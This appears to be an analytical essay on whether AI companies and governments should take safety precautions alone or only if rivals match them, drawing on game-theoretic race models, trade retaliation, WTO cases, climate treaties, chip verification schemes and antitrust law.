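A rival that understands this won't test just to get the company to test, because it expects the company to do so anyway. Its chance of matching falls to 10%, the same as if the company had gone first. The company still tests, but later, and gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 1.8 instead of the 2.0 it would have got by testing at once. Waiting had looked much better than testing at once, but it is worse when the rival anticipates what the company will do.

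A threat to withhold a safety measure is most believable from an actor that would lose by acting alone. A company that has told its staff, customers and several governments that three months of testing is essential can't easily persuade a rival that it would willingly skip it. A government has the same difficulty if it describes an AI system as a threat to its own citizens and then says it will leave the system alone until another country acts.

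The rival may not know how much the company values the testing, though, and a bluff doesn't have to work often. If the company will test anyway after a refusal, it loses only a tenth of the testing's value by bluffing. The bluff breaks even when the total chance of a match is a little over 12%, compared with 10% for going first. This is probably the best argument for a short delay with a real offer attached. But a bluff works less well the second time, because a rival that has seen the company test after one refusal will expect it to do so again.

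A company could try to make itself unable to give in, for example by signing a contract that forbids it to act until others have signed. This makes the threat more believable because the company would have to carry it out, but it also makes a failed threat more harmful, since the company then skips a measure that was worth taking.

The same problem comes up after an agreement, when each side promises to restrain itself and threatens to resume if the other cheats. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while the other advances. A country that catches its rival cheating therefore does better to resume racing, and the rival can expect it to. The example values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. If survival were worth more than 3, with nothing else changed, the country would do better to stay paused because a contested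 race would put too much at risk, so a government that fears AI enough can't credibly threaten to resume racing.

Gan sets this case aside by assuming a prisoner's dilemma throughout. Fudenberg and Koh find that it may matter less than it seems. In their model, two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat is believable only if the risk of disaster is low enough for racing to be a sensible reply to racing. At higher risk, the firms no longer need the threat, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. The model leaves out rivals who fear disaster to different degrees. If only one is very afraid, the other can race and rely on it to hold back.

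Fudenberg and Koh also calculate how much a firm loses if it slows down first and its rival doesn't follow. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, hoping that both will then keep to a safe speed. If the rival never slows, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than it would have earned by racing from the start. They chose the parameters for illustration, and the loss could be much larger in other cases. But when the loss is that small, even a small chance that the rival will follow is enough to justify slowing down first.

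Even a believable threat is useless if the country making it discovers the cheating too late. In Gan's example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, because a cheat who is caught loses a lot. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could catch up by cheating. It would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspections have to become more intensive as that time shrinks, and about 19 months into the pause they cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

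### Two states and a pause

The formula treats the rival's response as a fixed chance. Roussel and colleagues work out the response instead, by giving both sides the same kind of choice. Two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and four things determine what they get:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, which affects its chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
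- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states and can be larger than the prize. If C is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how much luck there is in who wins.

A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses and wins anyway does so safely. Writing s for a state's own safety level and t for its rival's (1 for a pause, 0.85 for a race), its expected payoff is

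chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [t × (1 − W) − (1 − t) × C]

Each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when C is above one threshold, and to pause even if its rival races when C is above a second, usually much higher threshold. These thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9 when the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. As the leader pulls ahead, its thresholds fall and the laggard's rise. Combining the two states' thresholds gives the model's four regions, shown here for three sizes of lead.

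| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

An offer to pause if the rival does is useful in only one of these regions, Trust, which is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony the leader should pause without waiting, and the laggard will then want to pause too. In Subversion the leader also wants to pause regardless, but the laggard would reject the offer. In Preemption at least one state would rather race than pause if its rival paused, so a promise alone fails. Trust is widest when the states are level and has disappeared by the time the leader has an 88% chance of winning.

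But going first might work in the Trust region too. If two level states put C at 5, pausing alone leaves a state about 0.11 worse off than a mutual race, while a mutual pause leaves it about 0.83 better off. It should be willing to pause first if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will follow. Waiting for a promise is safer, but on these numbers pausing first can also be reasonable.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other two variables. If W falls to 0.7, so that losing safely isn't a total loss, evenly matched states will pause together when C is above 0.8 and pause alone when it is above 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for pausing alone even more, from 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when luck plays a large part. A state that feels sure of how to build superintelligence is therefore harder to persuade to pause than one that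 is unsure.

Some of the model's assumptions make pausing look better than it is, chiefly the assumption that a state that pauses can still win. A state that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and if both pause, one of them still gets there, with no risk. Pausing in the model is therefore more like slow, perfectly careful development than a halt. If a paused state had no chance of beating a racing one, neither of two equal states would ever benefit from pausing alone, however terrible the catastrophe, because the rival would run the same 15% risk either way. The Safe Harmony region would then disappear for them. In the example with C at 5, a state would need a 34% chance that its rival would follow before it paused first, rather than 11%.

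The model also has only two states, and both take the same view of how bad losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would shrink the regions where pausing makes sense. They argue that governments are coming to see the cost of losing control as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the new safety institutes. This is decent evidence that people have become more worried, but it doesn't show whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 9. A government can set up a safety institute while being far from willing to pause. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the direction of the effect in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where shared risks that build up over time may create conditions for cooperation.

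### Safe first, then copy

Since each state moves only once, neither can react to the other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models the race as a long series of rounds. Two teams compete for a large prize, which goes to the first to complete a fixed number of development steps, or is shared if they finish together. They also divide a small market income in each round. A safe team pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, which is 1.5 in the main example. A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

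Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. Conditional players are safe in the first round, without waiting for the rival, and then copy what the rival did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race, where the prize is worth far more than the income along the way, the conditional strategy is no better than always being safe. Against a safe opponent, a safe team gets half the prize and an unsafe team gets all of it. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe team gets nothing and an unsafe team gets half. Across the two races, the unsafe team wins three times as much and finishes s times as fast, but it keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of disaster. So safety tends to win only when 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, that threshold is 78%.

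The threshold is the same for the conditional player because it responds too late. By the time it sees the first unsafe round, its rival is ahead. It can then match the rival's speed but can't close the gap, so it loses the entire prize. When p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%, both teams would be better off if both were safe. Between 33% and 78%, both race even though they would prefer that neither did, and a willingness to reciprocate doesn't help.

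More competitors make this worse. With five teams, the risk has to exceed 94% before safety tends to win. In that version, a conditional team stays safe only if every other team was safe in the last round, so one careless team is enough to make the conditional teams abandon safety.

In a long race, where the prize is a million steps away, the income from each round matters more, and losing one round to an unsafe rival is a trivial setback. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, always being safe wins only when the risk of disaster is above 64%, while the conditional strategy wins above 25%. The order reverses if an unsafe team has a 60% chance of being exposed by inspectors each round. Always being safe then wins at any level of risk, while the conditional strategy still requires a risk above 11%, because a team that copies its unsafe rival can be exposed too.

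Copying a rival therefore fails in the race that worries people most, a short one with a decisive prize. Starting unsafe and copying afterwards avoids the slow start, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds this to the list of strategies. In a related model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the most common strategy is to stay unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 10%, and to start unsafe and then copy when it is 60%. Starting safe and then copying is the most common strategy only when the maximum risk is 90%.

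The exact thresholds are less reliable than the argument about timing. Han and colleagues measure winnings per round, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times as valuable. That is why they find that unsafe development is better for everyone when the risk is below 33%. If the prize counted only once, teams in a short race would be better off with mutual safety at any level of risk, and they would tend to choose safety when the risk is above 67% instead of 78%. There would then be a wider range of risks at which teams tend to develop unsafely even though mutual safety would be better for them.

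The disaster in the basic model also hurts only the team that causes it. Han and colleagues try a version in which it hurts the rival too, but this changes very little in short races, because a safe team that has already lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. That is true only because the worst possible result in this model is to win nothing. The model can't represent a catastrophe that kills people, which would be much worse than losing a race, but Roussel and colleagues' C can.

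Another simplification is that every team is equally likely to face every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the players in networks instead. Arranging them in a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, barely changes the results, but unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest. The players never copy a rival's move from the last round, so these results don't support the conditional strategy.

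Settling the condition before the race starts does help. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let teams exchange pledges first. A conditional team develops safely if its rival also pledges and unsafely if the rival refuses. If a rival pledges and then breaks its pledge, the conditional team punishes it by slowing its progress. Refusing to pledge gives a rival no head start, because the conditional team develops safely only if its rival has also pledged.

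The best strategy depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, teams that race ahead and openly refuse to pledge dominate. At intermediate levels, the conditional teams dominate. When risk is high, the most common strategy is to be safe without asking for a pledge. This fits the simple formula quite well, since at high risk safety has a positive stand-alone value and there is no point in bargaining over it.

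But the pledges need strong enforcement. In the most favourable example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team, and slows the punisher by only 0.3. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams pledge, race anyway and survive. An AI company has no obvious way to slow a rival to a third of its speed. A regulator or a court might have one, and Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts, but a contract that one American company could enforce against another would be of little use against a Chinese company.

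## When an actor has little influence over its rivals

Withholding a safety measure can be worthwhile only if a rival might act to obtain it, and many governments and companies have nothing to withhold that their rivals want. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith asked a similar question about when a country should answer foreign duties on its goods with duties of its own. He thought retaliation could be good policy if it was likely to get the foreign duty repealed, because recovering a large market would usually be worth a period of more expensive imports. If repeal was unlikely, he thought retaliation would only add to the harm, because it would hurt almost everybody in the country, including those the foreign duty had already hurt.

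In Smith's example of success, England banned Flemish bonelace in 1697, and Flanders, then under Spanish rule, banned English woollens in return. Three years later England lifted its ban on condition that Flanders let the woollens back in. Flanders was much weaker than England, but it had a market that English wool merchants wanted. A small actor can therefore have a lot of influence if it has something its rival wants.

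### The small country's tariff

Economists later worked out that a country that cared only about its own gain and faced no retaliation would choose a tariff of 1/e. Here e is the elasticity of foreign export supply, the percentage by which foreigners sell more when the price they receive rises by 1%.

Suppose a country imports 100 tonnes of steel at $1,000 a tonne, and e is 5. Importing one more tonne, or 1% more, raises the price of every tonne by 0.2%, or $2. The extra tonne therefore costs the country about $1,200, although its buyer pays only $1,002. A 20% tariff, which is 1/5, makes buyers take the full cost into account. They import less, so foreign sellers lower their price and bear part of the tariff.

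A small country can buy as much steel as it wants without moving the world price. For such a country e is effectively infinite, so its optimal tariff, 1/e, is zero. Breuss (2004) gives the standard result that the optimal tariff is positive for a large trader and zero for a small one.

The small country's tariff also gives it little bargaining power. Foreign steelmakers can get the same price elsewhere, so they lose almost nothing from the tariff and would offer almost nothing to have it removed. The country's own buyers pay all of it. Keeping the tariff until other countries cut theirs costs the country money every year and puts hardly any pressure on them. The theory applies to countries that are small in the market concerned, and a country with a tiny economy can still be a large buyer or seller of one product.

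### Antigua and Ecuador

Two small countries have tried to pressure much larger ones through the World Trade Organization (WTO). If a member loses a WTO case and doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to suspend some of its obligations to the loser, up to the value of the damage.

Antigua and Barbuda had built up an internet gambling industry as its tourism revenues fell. In 2003 it complained about American laws that shut its companies out of the US market, and it won. In December 2007 arbitrators put the damage at $21 million a year, according to *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, a case record kept by USTR, the American government's trade office. Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008) reported that Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion and the United States had suggested $500,000.

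ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes Antigua's argument that ordinary sanctions would barely affect the United States but would do great harm to Antigua, the same problem a small country has with tariffs. The arbitrators therefore let it target American intellectual property, a tactic called *cross-retaliation*. In principle, Antigua could have sold American films or software without paying their owners. Intellectual Property Watch (2013) reported on the authorisation in January 2013, more than five years after the arbitrators' decision.

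Antigua chose to seek a settlement rather than use this right. By 2017 the United States owed about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to New (2017), in *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*. A year later Antigua's ambassador put the loss at $315 million, or $21 million for each of 15 years. Miles (2018), in *Antigua 'losing all hope' of U.S. payout in gambling dispute*, reported that the total was more than a quarter of Antigua's annual GDP. It was less than 0.002% of American GDP. The American ambassador replied that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and that the United States had repeatedly offered to settle. In August 2026 Washington was still refusing to pay, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*.

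Ecuador did somewhat better against the European Union's restrictions on banana imports. It asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million and, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), said that acting against European goods would not be "practicable or effective". The European Commission's *WT/DS27* records that Ecuador received authorisation for $201.6 million in May 2000, including for cross-retaliation, and reached an understanding with the EU on 30 April 2001. According to E-International Relations' *Why Do Developing Countries Not Systematically Use “Cross-Retaliation” To Secure Compliance*, Ecuador never carried out the threat.

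It's hard to say how much the threat achieved. The United States was challenging the same banana rules with its own authorisation, for $191.4 million, and reached its understanding with the EU 19 days before Ecuador did. These understandings didn't end the dispute, and both countries had to win another ruling in 2008, according to Barnes Richardson's *U.S., Ecuador Prevail in EU-Bananas Dispute at WTO* (2008).

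Small countries have had more success with the rulings themselves. E-International Relations counts 436 WTO complaints up to April 2012 and only six compliance proceedings that ended with a finding of non-compliance. Costa Rica, for example, won concessions from the United States in a dispute over underwear. Large countries probably comply because they want others to obey the rulings they win, and Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States brought more than 60% of the early complaints. This is an example of Keohane's diffuse reciprocity. It gives a small country influence that it couldn't get by threatening anyone, but AI developers have no comparable court.

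### The example with less influence

The company in the earlier example had a 40% chance of getting its rival to test by making an offer, and a 10% chance of doing so by testing first. Suppose a smaller company has only a 5% chance either way (w = f = 0.05). A match is still worth 10 to it, and delay still reduces the value by a tenth. The same formula gives these results.

| Stand-alone value (u) | Going first | Waiting |
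|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 0.4 |

When u is 1, the influential company does almost twice as well by waiting, but the smaller company does three times as well by going first. Waiting would be better for the smaller company only if its chance of getting an offer accepted rose from 5% to about 15%.

Even if most of the benefit depends on its rivals and its own measure hardly matters, a small actor does no better here by waiting, because an offer is no more likely than an example to bring about a match. If a match were worth 100 instead of 10, going first would give 6 and waiting about 4.5.

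With so little influence, the decision depends almost entirely on the measure's stand-alone value, u. The company should go first if u is above roughly zero, but not if u is −2, because the small chance of being followed is worth only 0.5. It can still offer to test if its rival does, since the offer has almost no downside, but 19 times out of 20 it will have no effect.

### Influence over rivals and influence over the risk

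An actor can have little influence over its rivals' decisions and still have a large effect on the total danger. In the formula, w and f measure its influence over the rival, and u includes the danger it can remove by itself. Its influence can be high or low regardless of how much danger it can remove by itself.

| | Large effect on total risk | Small effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Much influence over rivals** | A leading company whose models others race to match | A middle power that controls a scarce supply |
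| **Little influence over rivals** | A trailing company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download | A middle power with no scarce supply and no frontier company |

The leading company has the hardest choice. Rivals would notice its offer, so waiting for them to answer might work, but until they do, the world's most capable system goes without the precaution.

The Netherlands is an example of a middle power with a scarce supply, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Safety rules for Dutch AI developers would hardly change the global risk, but the American and Chinese governments both care a great deal about what ASML may export. A Dutch government that wanted something from them could reasonably attach a condition to its export policy. Its freedom to do so would be limited, however, since it has already tightened its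 export rules partly under American pressure.

The trailing company is in nearly the opposite position. OpenAI wouldn't slow down just because a company a year behind it did. But if that company publishes an *open-weight* model, one that anybody can download and run, users can strip out its safeguards and the company can't take it back. Careful testing before publication could prevent a lot of harm even if no other company tested anything. The main exception is when equally capable and unguarded models are already available.

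A middle power with neither kind of influence can still protect itself. For example, it can strengthen its hospitals and power grid against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it has no reason to wait for China. Banning its own companies from training frontier models would achieve very little, because none of them was going to train one anyway.

### Many small actors

One objection is that small actors' risk reductions add up. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 9.6%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 9.1%, and if all ten do, it falls to 4.9%. Each developer therefore removes about half a percentage point whether or not the others do the same.

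Misuse can differ from accidents because an attacker can switch to any model that is still unprotected. In that case, the measure works only if every developer adopts it, so a threshold pledge is better than acting alone. Much of the disagreement about whether a small developer's precautions matter is therefore about whether the danger comes mainly from accidents or from misuse.

Even with accidents, the developer bears the whole burden of its precaution while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. A country of 10 million people has about one eight-hundredth of the world's population. If its government counts only benefits to its own citizens, u can be negative for a measure that is very good for humanity. The combined effect of many small actors is a strong reason to adopt the measure if they care about other people's safety, but a much weaker one otherwise.

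They can also combine into a group large enough to bargain. Suppose a bloc of middle powers would have a 40% chance of getting a rival to accept its offer, but the delay in forming it loses 30% of the value. For a member with u at 1, a bloc that forms is worth about 3.1, compared with 1.5 for acting alone. A member that holds back its own measure while waiting, and drops it if the bloc never forms, therefore needs the bloc to have about an even chance of forming to justify the wait.

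A country can also build influence with less sacrifice, by becoming good at testing models, so that companies want its judgement, or by supporting rules that larger countries find useful to obey. It can do either without holding back a measure that is already worth taking, and it should judge its chances of swaying rivals by the influence it has now.

### Actors who think alike

Another objection is that a company's decision may be linked to its rivals' decisions even if it has no effect on them. Rival AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same research and face similar commercial pressure. If one concludes that it should test for longer, that is some evidence that the others are reaching the same conclusion. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

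Taking the link into account can change the result a lot. If doing so raises f from 5% to 25%, going first is worth 0.5 even when u is −2. Waiting is worth slightly less, still 0.4, if w stays at 5%.

But w probably wouldn't stay there. If both companies reason alike and each publicly offers to test if the other does, both will test. Similarity is therefore a reason to make such an offer as well as a reason to go first, but not a reason to delay without making an offer.

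Philosophers also disagree about whether such evidence should count. Causal decision theorists think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and a company's decision to test doesn't cause its rival to test. Even if it should count, a small actor's decision is only weak evidence about what its larger rivals will do. A middle power's situation is very different from that of the United States, so its decision is mostly evidence about other middle powers.

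### When followers copy the leader

A leading company with no influence over its Chinese rivals' decisions may still be able to slow them down by pausing. If they make progress partly by copying the leader, they will have less to copy when it pauses. This effect doesn't require any rival's agreement, so it belongs in the leader's stand-alone value. A pause could therefore achieve something even if China would reject every offer.

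The best-known form of copying is *distillation*, where a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, at least one follower valued the leader's newest work highly. But these are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also used them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

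Other evidence suggests that followers depend less on leaders. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed one, although OpenAI had hidden its model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they may still have benefited from knowing that the approach worked. Open-weight developers also build on one another, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to train smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They could continue even if every leading American company stopped. No public estimate seems to separate the progress followers owe to leaders from the progress they would make anyway.

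The size of that share affects how quickly a follower catches up. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets half of its progress from copying. If it lost that half as soon as the leader stopped, it would need 12 months to catch up, as the follower does in Gan's scenario. In practice it would probably catch up sooner, because it could keep copying everything the leader had already released, so dependence on copying does more to stop a follower from overtaking the leader than from catching up.

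So a pause by the leader would probably slow the world's progress and narrow the leader's advantage. Critics of a pause by one country worry most about the narrower lead, because a close race leaves less time for caution later, when the systems are more dangerous. They also expect followers to depend less on leaders over time, so a pause would slow followers most early on, when slowing them matters least. Supporters reply that the extra time is useful whenever it comes. Which side is right depends partly on how soon followers could do without the leader, and nobody has good evidence on that.

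The type of pause also matters. Distillation requires access to a model, so a company that stopped releasing new models but kept training them would prevent much of the copying and keep its lead. This would slow its followers without slowing its own most dangerous work.

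## When waiting for a rival does harm

A conditional commitment produces nothing but delay if both sides are waiting for each other, if nobody has defined what counts as a match, if nobody can observe one, if the law forbids the rivals to agree on a match, or if the condition is a pretext. Climate policy has had most of these problems, while the treaty that protects the ozone layer largely avoided them.

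### Each side waits for the other

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, opposed the United States signing any agreement that set new limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. Sixty-five senators from both parties sponsored it in July 1997, a few months before governments met in Kyoto to set such limits.

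The developing countries thought the rich ones should act first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, they argued that they emitted far less, in total and per person. Governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the Kyoto talks would impose no new commitments on developing countries. The senators mentioned this exemption in their resolution, so they knew that Kyoto was very unlikely to meet their condition.

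American negotiators still agreed at Kyoto to cut emissions to 7% below their 1990 level (Congressional Record, 1998). President Clinton never sent the treaty to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* attributes the failure to the treaty's violation of the resolution, but that is probably too simple, because many senators also objected to the cost. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and it didn't commit the Senate to approve a treaty that met its conditions. The Senate could therefore have refused even if every developing country had accepted limits.

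The condition also spread to measures that didn't need a treaty. When Clinton said the country couldn't wait for a ratified treaty before acting, a senator cited the resolution against him in a 1997 speech, archived on the government's govinfo site. But the resolution covered only international agreements, and Congress could have cut emissions at home without one.

AI diplomacy may have had a similar problem. *MAD problem*, an article citing people familiar with the talks, reports that in 2024 Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on chip exports. If so, they demanded a large concession before holding talks that would have required them to give up very little.

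Expecting a deal can also make behaviour worse in the meantime. The economists Julien Beccherle and Jean Tirole argued this in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2011). In their model, countries decide how much to pollute now and bargain later. A country that cleans up early would pollute little even if the talks failed, so the others have less to fear from failure and offer it worse terms than they would offer a country that kept polluting. Each country therefore pollutes more than it would from free riding alone. AI companies that expected a future agreement to preserve their relative positions would have a similar reason to rush beforehand, though nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

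### Nobody has defined a match

In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. This was a better design than the Senate's because most of the cut went ahead even without matching commitments from other countries.

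But the leaders didn't say how they would measure comparability. Two countries' efforts can look equal when measured per person but very unequal when measured by cost, or the other way round. Around the Copenhagen summit of 2009, Australia, Norway and Japan also attached conditions to their more ambitious targets, so several governments were waiting for others to meet a standard of effort that they hadn't agreed on.

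The EU never adopted the 30% target. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that it would cost €81 billion a year by 2020, compared with €48 billion for the 20% target. Two years earlier it had expected the 20% target alone to cost €70 billion. The estimated cost of cutting emissions had fallen a lot, partly because of the recession, but the EU kept the same condition. EU emissions were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and about 31% below it in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The EU had used the extra ten percentage points as a bargaining chip for a decade, and it's hard to find any concession it gained in return.

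David MacKay, Peter Cramton and colleagues proposed a clearer condition in *Price Carbon — I Will If You Will* (2015). Countries would negotiate one minimum carbon price instead of separate targets, and each would accept it on condition that the others did. To illustrate the appeal, imagine a game in which ten people have $10 each, and an organiser doubles whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally. A player who puts in $1 gets back only 20 cents of it, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if each player names an amount and all ten must pay the lowest amount named, naming $10 is safe, because nobody pays it unless everyone does, and then each ends up with $20.

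The rule works only if someone can enforce payment. MacKay and colleagues suggested trade penalties, along with transfers to poorer countries because the same price is a heavier burden for them.

AI has no equivalent of the carbon price. The computing power used in training is probably the closest, and the law firm Holland & Knight lists it among the limits Amodei suggested for companies. But better methods get more capability out of the same chips, so a limit that is adequate this year may be too loose next year. Anthropic's clause requires comparing the quality of rivals' safety arguments, which is even harder. Governments aren't ready to make such comparisons either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier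 AI.

### Nobody can see whether the rival has matched

Even a well-defined condition is useless if neither side can tell whether the other has met it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed solution for AI in which every advanced AI chip would carry an extra processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of new chips. If they checked one in a thousand and a country had slipped in 1,000 doctored chips, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them.

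Aarne and Petrie also model how quickly the other side would have to discover a breach. Two equal powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one cheats, the other races too as soon as it finds out. Three numbers determine whether cheating pays:

- V is the value of winning the race.
- r is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both sides, as is losing.
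- q is the chance that the power that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

The agreement holds if V × (1 − r) × q is less than 1.

How quickly cheating is detected affects q. If the other side notices immediately, the two start racing almost level and q is close to 50%. A power that cheats in secret for a year starts with a lead, so q is higher. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, where V is 1.5 and r is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. The same formula gives these limits for other values.

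| Value of winning (V) | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

In the bottom row, no inspection system could sustain the agreement, because a power that cheats first has at least an even chance of winning. In the middle row, inspectors would have to catch a cheat almost immediately unless both sides thought a race was very dangerous. Faster detection therefore helps most when each side would gain something by winning, but not an enormous amount.

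The model probably slightly overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 70%. An agreement is also harder to reach than to keep, since one side may already be ahead. With V at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer an equal agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Below that, the laggard would have to offer concessions.

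The type of chip matters too. If chips only report violations, a country that abandons the agreement can switch all its computing power to forbidden work almost immediately. Chips that block violations prevent this, but a country that found a way around the block could get further ahead while its rivals' chips were still blocked.

On this account, an agreement doesn't depend on trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reaches the same conclusion from her experience working internationally against money laundering. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that inspectors only need to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". She also proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If those signs appeared, both countries would slow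 or pause specified kinds of development.

Others doubt that any such pact is realistic. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects that China would sign an AI agreement and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who interviewed arms-control negotiators, also expect no treaty if things continue as they are. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to confidently verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing binding or verifiable commitments.

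The Harrises' point about technology is the most useful of these objections, because engineers can work on it. NIPP's objection is harder to answer if China would cheat under any inspection system. But an American who believes that and says "we'll slow down if China does" is setting a condition he thinks will never be met. He may still be right to oppose slowing down, but he should defend that decision without presenting it as an offer.

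### The law forbids agreeing on it

American AI companies may break the law if they agree with each other to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. For more legitimate collaborations, they weigh the benefits against the harms. A promise to develop AI more slowly could look like a restriction on output.

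An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they allege that the companies made an anticompetitive agreement to slow down, and cite executives' public endorsements of Amodei's proposal. The allegation is unproven, and publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of a contract. But the lawsuit shows the legal risk a company takes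 when it answers a rival's offer.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down by itself. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also notes that any company may set the pace of its own models. So antitrust law can explain why companies haven't made an agreement, but not why one of them has skipped a precaution worth taking alone.

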